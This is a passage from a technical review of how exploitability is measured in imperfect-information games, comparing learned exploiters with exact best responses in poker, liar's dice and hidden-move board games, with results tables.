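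Timbers and colleagues measured this shortfall in games where the exact answer is known. Their exploiter combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it can use the fixed opponent's strategy to infer which hidden cards are likely. The table gives the duality gap, which is the total the two players could gain by deviating, and the part of it that the exploiter found. Hold'em values are in big blinds, the larger forced bet.

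| Game | Strategy under test | Gap found | True gap | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker (a tiny poker game) | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained by reinforcement learning | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
| Liar's dice | Random | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's dice | Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Hold'em with few bet sizes | Random | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |
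| Hold'em with few bet sizes | Always call | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |

In the last row, a bracket based on the learned exploiter would be too narrow by 0.72 big blinds. An older method designed for poker found 2.31 of the 2.33 against the player who always calls, but only 5.69 of the 8.80 against the random player. Each method gives a lower bound on the gap, so the larger of the two bounds is also valid, and it reaches about 99% of the gap in both cases.

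Learning a best reply is also slow. In Leduc poker, it takes 150 seconds, while computing an exact best reply takes 30 microseconds, so learning makes sense only where exact computation is infeasible.

Their chess experiment shows that a failed search for an exploit does not prove that none exists. The exploiter learned to beat a chess program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Yet the fully trained program could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, so better play was possible. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter never won a game early on and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the exploiter beat a strong program by steering games into final positions that the program wrongly scored as wins for itself.

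### What measurements from 2025 and 2026 add

Recent papers still often report a lower bound on exploitability from learned exploiters. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. Their average reward fell from about 1.0 per round against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the bound would also fall if the exploiters found a smaller share of the available gain. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems of thousands of agents, trains three exploiters by different methods and reports the best result. This tightens the lower bound, but the best exploiter should be scored on separate games from those used to choose it, or selection bias will inflate the estimate.

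Where exact best responses can be computed, they give the maximum expected winnings against each opponent, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a poker program's winnings as a share of that maximum. In Leduc poker, the maximum is 2.375 big blinds per hand against a random player and 3.208 against another test opponent, so raw winnings against different opponents are not comparable.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, extended exact measurement to much larger games. Many earlier papers on learned play reported exact results only for Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact best replies in under two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets each. The games are a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which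 players cannot see each other's moves. The software avoids listing whole strategies by computing the expected payoff of each action sequence against the fixed opponent, then working backwards through the information sets and choosing the best action at each.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods over about 7,000 training runs. PSRO did poorly in most of the games, and simpler methods, in which a single program improves gradually by playing against itself, did best. In liar's dice, PSRO lost to the best of these by an average of 0.49 per game, winning only about a quarter of its games. PSRO sometimes reached an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, where the first player has a pure strategy that always wins. They caution that they tested only the original PSRO, for 10 million steps per run, and that all the methods seemed to improve with longer training.

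The experiment does not separate the error of the learned replies from the slowness of double oracle itself. But the same software also ran fictitious play with exact replies, which removes the error of learned replies. The table shows the result after 512 rounds, next to a method that runs a separate regret-minimising learner at every information set. Exploitability is half the duality gap, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

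| Game | Value | Payoff under fictitious play | Exploitability, fictitious play | Exploitability, separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-move Hex, a blocked move loses the turn | 0.384 | 0.358 | 0.193 | 0.0010 |
| Hidden-move tic-tac-toe | 0.667 | 0.662 | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Hidden-move tic-tac-toe, a blocked move loses the turn | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

In the last game, the average payoff under fictitious play is within 0.01 of the value, but the certified bracket around the value is 0.57 wide. Without exact best responses, a program could not determine whether this estimate was accurate.
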